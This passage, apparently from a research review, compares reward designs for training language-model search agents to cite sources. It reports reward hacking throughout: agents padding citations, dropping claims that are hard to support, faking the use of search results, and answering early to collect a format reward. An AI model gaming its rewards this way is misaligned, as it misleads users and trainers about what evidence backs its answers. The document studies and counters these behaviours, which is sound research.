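| The whole text | every passage fails | 2.3 |

Citing A alone earns nothing under SelfCite's rule, since the model can still read B. Citing both earns the full reward, and so does citing everything. A real model might assign the statement a slightly lower probability when unrelated text is included, but this penalty for extra text is weak, which helps explain why SelfCite needs a length limit. The reward also undervalues sources for well-known facts, because the model assigns those facts a high probability even without a source.

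Choosing citations with this reward raised citation F1, as judged by GPT-4o, from 73.8 to 77.5 on average over five test sets. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones. Both answers in each training pair had the same text, so the comparisons did not reward dropping claims, and the correctness of the model's answers hardly changed (69.6 before and 69.8 after).

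The comparisons did give it a reason to pad. The chosen citations tended to be slightly longer, by about 12% on the test sets, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. To prevent this, the researchers used length balancing. If the rejected answer had shorter citations, they added random sentences from nearby, so that length no longer showed which answer was better. They also trained a model without this step:

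| Training | Citation recall | Citation precision | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, with length balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 105.7 |
| 2,000 examples, without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 152.9 |
| 8,000 examples | 63.6 | 75.3 | 195.2 |

Without balancing, citations became 83% longer and precision fell by 15 points. The added length came from extra sentences from one text, not extra sources, but the padding hypothesis predicts this pattern, and a small difference in the training examples was enough to cause it. Balancing kept the problem small with 2,000 examples. With 8,000, citations became longer than ever, apparently even with balancing. The researchers attribute this partly to their training method, which has no constraint, such as a KL penalty, to keep the trained model close to a reference model.

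*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a removal test to search agents, out of concern that they may learn to call search tools without using the results. After each search, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the useful ones. For one randomly chosen step per answer, the training program replaces the cited results with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of a "helpful" verdict falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.7. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, the program instead inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in the probability of a "helpful" verdict.

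This test makes it harder to fake the use of evidence but doesn't discourage padding. The program replaces all the cited results together, so an agent that receives five results and needs only one can cite all five without lowering its reward. If two results are useful and the agent cites only one, the other stays in place and keeps the verdict at "helpful", which lowers the reward. The test also covers a verdict made during the search, not the claims in the final answer.

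A language-model judge rated the complete method, which includes other rewards, the most accurate of the systems compared on all seven question sets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, for example, it scored 78.0 and the next best system scored 67.4. Testing two steps per answer instead of one made training more stable and raised the final score. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced a search result with the word "content". Their agent called it unhelpful and tried another tool, while a competing agent wrote as if it had found the information. These results don't show whether the agent cited more or fewer sources.

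### A fixed list of facts to support

CaRR, the reward in *Chaining the Evidence*, sets out before training which facts an answer has to support. Its training questions are puzzles with one short answer and several unnamed people, places or things along the way. A language model breaks each puzzle into single facts with blanks. Take the question "When was the university founded where the designer of this bridge studied?" The facts would be:

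- [designer] designed the bridge
- [designer] studied at [university]
- [university] was founded in [year]

Each fact has to pass three checks:

1. The answer names everything that belongs in the blanks.
2. The cited pages, taken together, fully support the completed fact.
3. A chain of supported facts connects it to the final answer.

The reward is the share of facts that pass. Suppose the agent fills in every blank, but no page it cites gives the place where the designer studied. That fact fails, and so does the one about the bridge, because without it nothing connects the designer to the year. Only one of the three facts passes, so the reward is 1/3.

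Because the list of facts is fixed, a policy can't raise its reward by dropping a listed fact. However, the reward does little to discourage padding. Citing a page that supports none of the listed facts doesn't lower the reward, and citing a doubtful page might raise it by supplying missing support. The break-even probability is therefore 0, as it is for recall alone. The program reads at most 20 cited addresses per answer to stop agents from citing pages in bulk, but the agents cited only about four, so they could add many more before reaching the limit.

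The paper gives the number of cited pages for three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent, on questions with about ten listed facts each:

| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported | Facts supported and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Imitation, then a reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Imitation, then a reward for correct answers and CaRR | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

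In a rare count of citations with and without a citation reward, the agent trained with CaRR cited 23% more pages than the one trained only for correct answers, and it supported 25% more facts. The extra pages therefore seem to have added evidence, although the averages don't show whether every page contributed. The comparison also covers only questions that all three agents could solve, so it might miss padding on harder ones, where an agent has more reason to guess.

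The list is hard to write for other kinds of questions, because a request for a report doesn't specify everything a good answer should contain, whereas a puzzle already includes the facts. The researchers acknowledge this limit. Their agents did write better reports on DeepResearch Bench after training on puzzles, but the scores the researchers report are for content and readability, not citations.

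### Paying only when the answer is correct

CaRR's reward for supported facts counts only if the final answer is right. Let *C* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let *F* be the share of facts that pass, and let *F*max be the highest share among the answers sampled for the same question. The total reward is

(1 − α) × *C* + α × *C* × *F* / *F*max.

With α at 0.3, the value the researchers chose, a correct answer scores between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one scores 0 however well it cites. They trained a smaller agent with several variants and measured its accuracy on four sets of search questions:

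| Variant | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (correct answers only) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| α = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| α = 0.3, without the check on names | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| α = 0.3, without the check on connections | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
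| α = 0.3, facts also rewarded in wrong answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Without the check on connections, the agent learned to fill blanks with names that fitted a single fact but were unrelated to the answer. The table has no variant without the citation check, so it doesn't separate the effect of citing sources from the effect of having to name every step.

The last row is the worst on three of the four sets and scores below the "correct answers only" row on all four. Early in training, most answers in a group may be wrong or unfinished. A wrong answer with several supported facts then scores above the group's average, and GRPO makes that answer more likely.

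Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, found a similar problem with a reward for correct formatting. They were training a search agent to answer medical questions in Chinese. When they added the format reward to every answer, the format score rose steadily, but the correctness score fluctuated without clear improvement. The agent had learned to produce an answer, right or wrong, before it ran out of room, because that earned the format reward. They then changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for anything else, and both scores rose.

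The experiment was about format, not citations, but a citation reward could draw training away from correctness in the same way if well-cited answers are easier to learn than correct ones. Gating prevents this. It doesn't stop padding, because it doesn't change the value of an additional citation in a correct answer. It protects against claim dropping only where a missing claim would make the answer count as wrong.

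Gating also needs a known answer, which medical puzzles have but research reports don't. For a report, a designer could require a minimum score on content criteria before rewarding citations, but the policy could still drop any claim that the criteria don't cover.

### Different rewards at different stages

An agent needs recall most while it is looking for evidence, and precision most when it decides what to show the reader. Zhao and colleagues applied this to MCite-RL, the model that cites by drawing a box on a page image. They reward the last crop for covering the evidence and the final box for overlapping with it.

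Coverage was harmful as the only citation reward but helped when combined with overlap. On financial documents, which were not in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model's overlap score was 37.2% with both rewards and 30.2% with overlap alone. A judge model also checked whether each box contained enough direct evidence without redundant material. It approved 44.8% of the boxes from the model trained with both rewards and 25.1% from the one trained without coverage. The benefit was less consistent for a 3-billion-parameter model, whose overlap score on one of the three test sets was slightly higher without the coverage reward.

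A text version might reward an agent first for retrieving every page it needs, then for citing only the pages that support its claims. The agent would then have no reason to cite a page just because it was right to open it. The image task relies on regions that people marked as correct in advance, so a text version would need marked sources or a verifier that judges each source separately. MCite-RL provides no evidence about whether agents would drop claims, because it gives one short answer per question and cites one region.

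Ma and colleagues vary the rewards over the course of training instead. Early on, the reward for an answer depends mostly on whether the cited evidence supports it. As the agent gets more questions right, the weight shifts to correctness. The weight on support is

σ(κ(τ − recent average correctness)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The two rewards count equally when average correctness reaches τ, and κ determines how abrupt the change is. A fixed average of the two rewards led to slower early learning and a lower final score. Removing the support reward altogether made training unstable, and it often collapsed. In principle, the shift reduces the incentive to pad or to drop difficult claims late in training, since support then counts for less, but the experiments didn't measure either.

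### Choosing the citations after writing

How the policy cites matters less if another model can correct its citations. In the Generate-then-Refine method of Qian and colleagues, one model writes a cited answer and a second model, the refiner, revises the citations. For each sentence of the answer, the refiner reads the question, the sources and the sentence, and outputs only the numbers of the sources that the sentence should cite.

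To create training examples, Qian and colleagues took sentences from existing answers, removed the citations, and used an entailment classifier to test every possible combination of sources, or 31 combinations per sentence for five sources. They had first tried training the refiner to undo random additions and deletions of citations, but the original citations weren't good enough. Language models that were given a few examples in the prompt, without training, made the citations worse.

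The trained refiner raised citation F1 for every model on all three datasets, mostly through precision. These are three of the results, by ALCE's definitions:

| Model and questions | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B on ASQA | 61.6 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-8B on ELI5 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-7B on WebGLM-QA | 77.5 | 73.0 | 80.5 | 87.6 |

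Recall fell in some cases, so the refiner sometimes removed citations that a sentence needed. The same entailment classifier had chosen the training citations and scored the results, which could have inflated the gains. Qian and colleagues therefore rescored the answers of two models with GPT-3.5-turbo. The new scores were noticeably different but also showed that the citations had improved.

The refiner leaves the text unchanged, so it can't remove or correct claims, and a false statement stays in the answer with or without a citation. It also can't find good sources for text that the writer didn't base on any. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ASQA questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7, compared with 73.6 when ChatGPT had read the passages first.

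Qian and colleagues applied the refiner to finished answers, not during the writer's training. If a developer used it in training, the effect would depend on what the reward measured. A reward for content alone would remove the incentive to pad citations, but also the incentive to prefer claims that the sources support. Rewarding the recall of the refined answer would restore the incentive to prefer supported claims. Padding would still not raise the reward, because the refiner chooses the citations, but the writer could again raise its reward by dropping claims that are hard to support.

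### Comparing the proposals

The compute requirements below are for training, and those given per claim assume three citations. For comparison, DR Tulu's citation reward takes two verifier calls per cited claim, and ALCE's precision rule takes up to seven.

| Proposal | Does it stop padding? | Does it stop claim dropping? | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on citations | Only above the limit | No, and a low limit can encourage it | None |
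| Penalty for irrelevant citations (*To Answer or to Abstain*) | Irrelevant sources, but not necessarily redundant ones | No | About 1 per answer |
| Deleting one citation at a time | Yes, but it also penalizes useful corroboration | No | 4 per claim |
| Deleting all cited text (*SelfCite*) | Only with a length limit and length balancing | Avoids the incentive, since the compared answers have the same text | None, but 2 probability calculations per set of citations |
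| Replacing cited search results (Ma and colleagues) | No | No | None, but 1 short extra calculation per answer |
| Fixed list of facts (*Chaining the Evidence*) | No | Yes, for facts on the list | 2 per answer, plus 1 call per question to write the list |
| Paying only for correct answers (Lin and colleagues) | No | Only for claims that the correctness check covers | 1 correctness check per answer |
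| Coverage first, overlap last (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, for surplus area in images | Not tested | None if people have marked the evidence |
| Refining after writing (Qian and colleagues) | Removes many irrelevant citations | Can't cause it, but can't restore claims already missing | Up to 31 per training sentence with five sources, then 1 refiner call per sentence in use |
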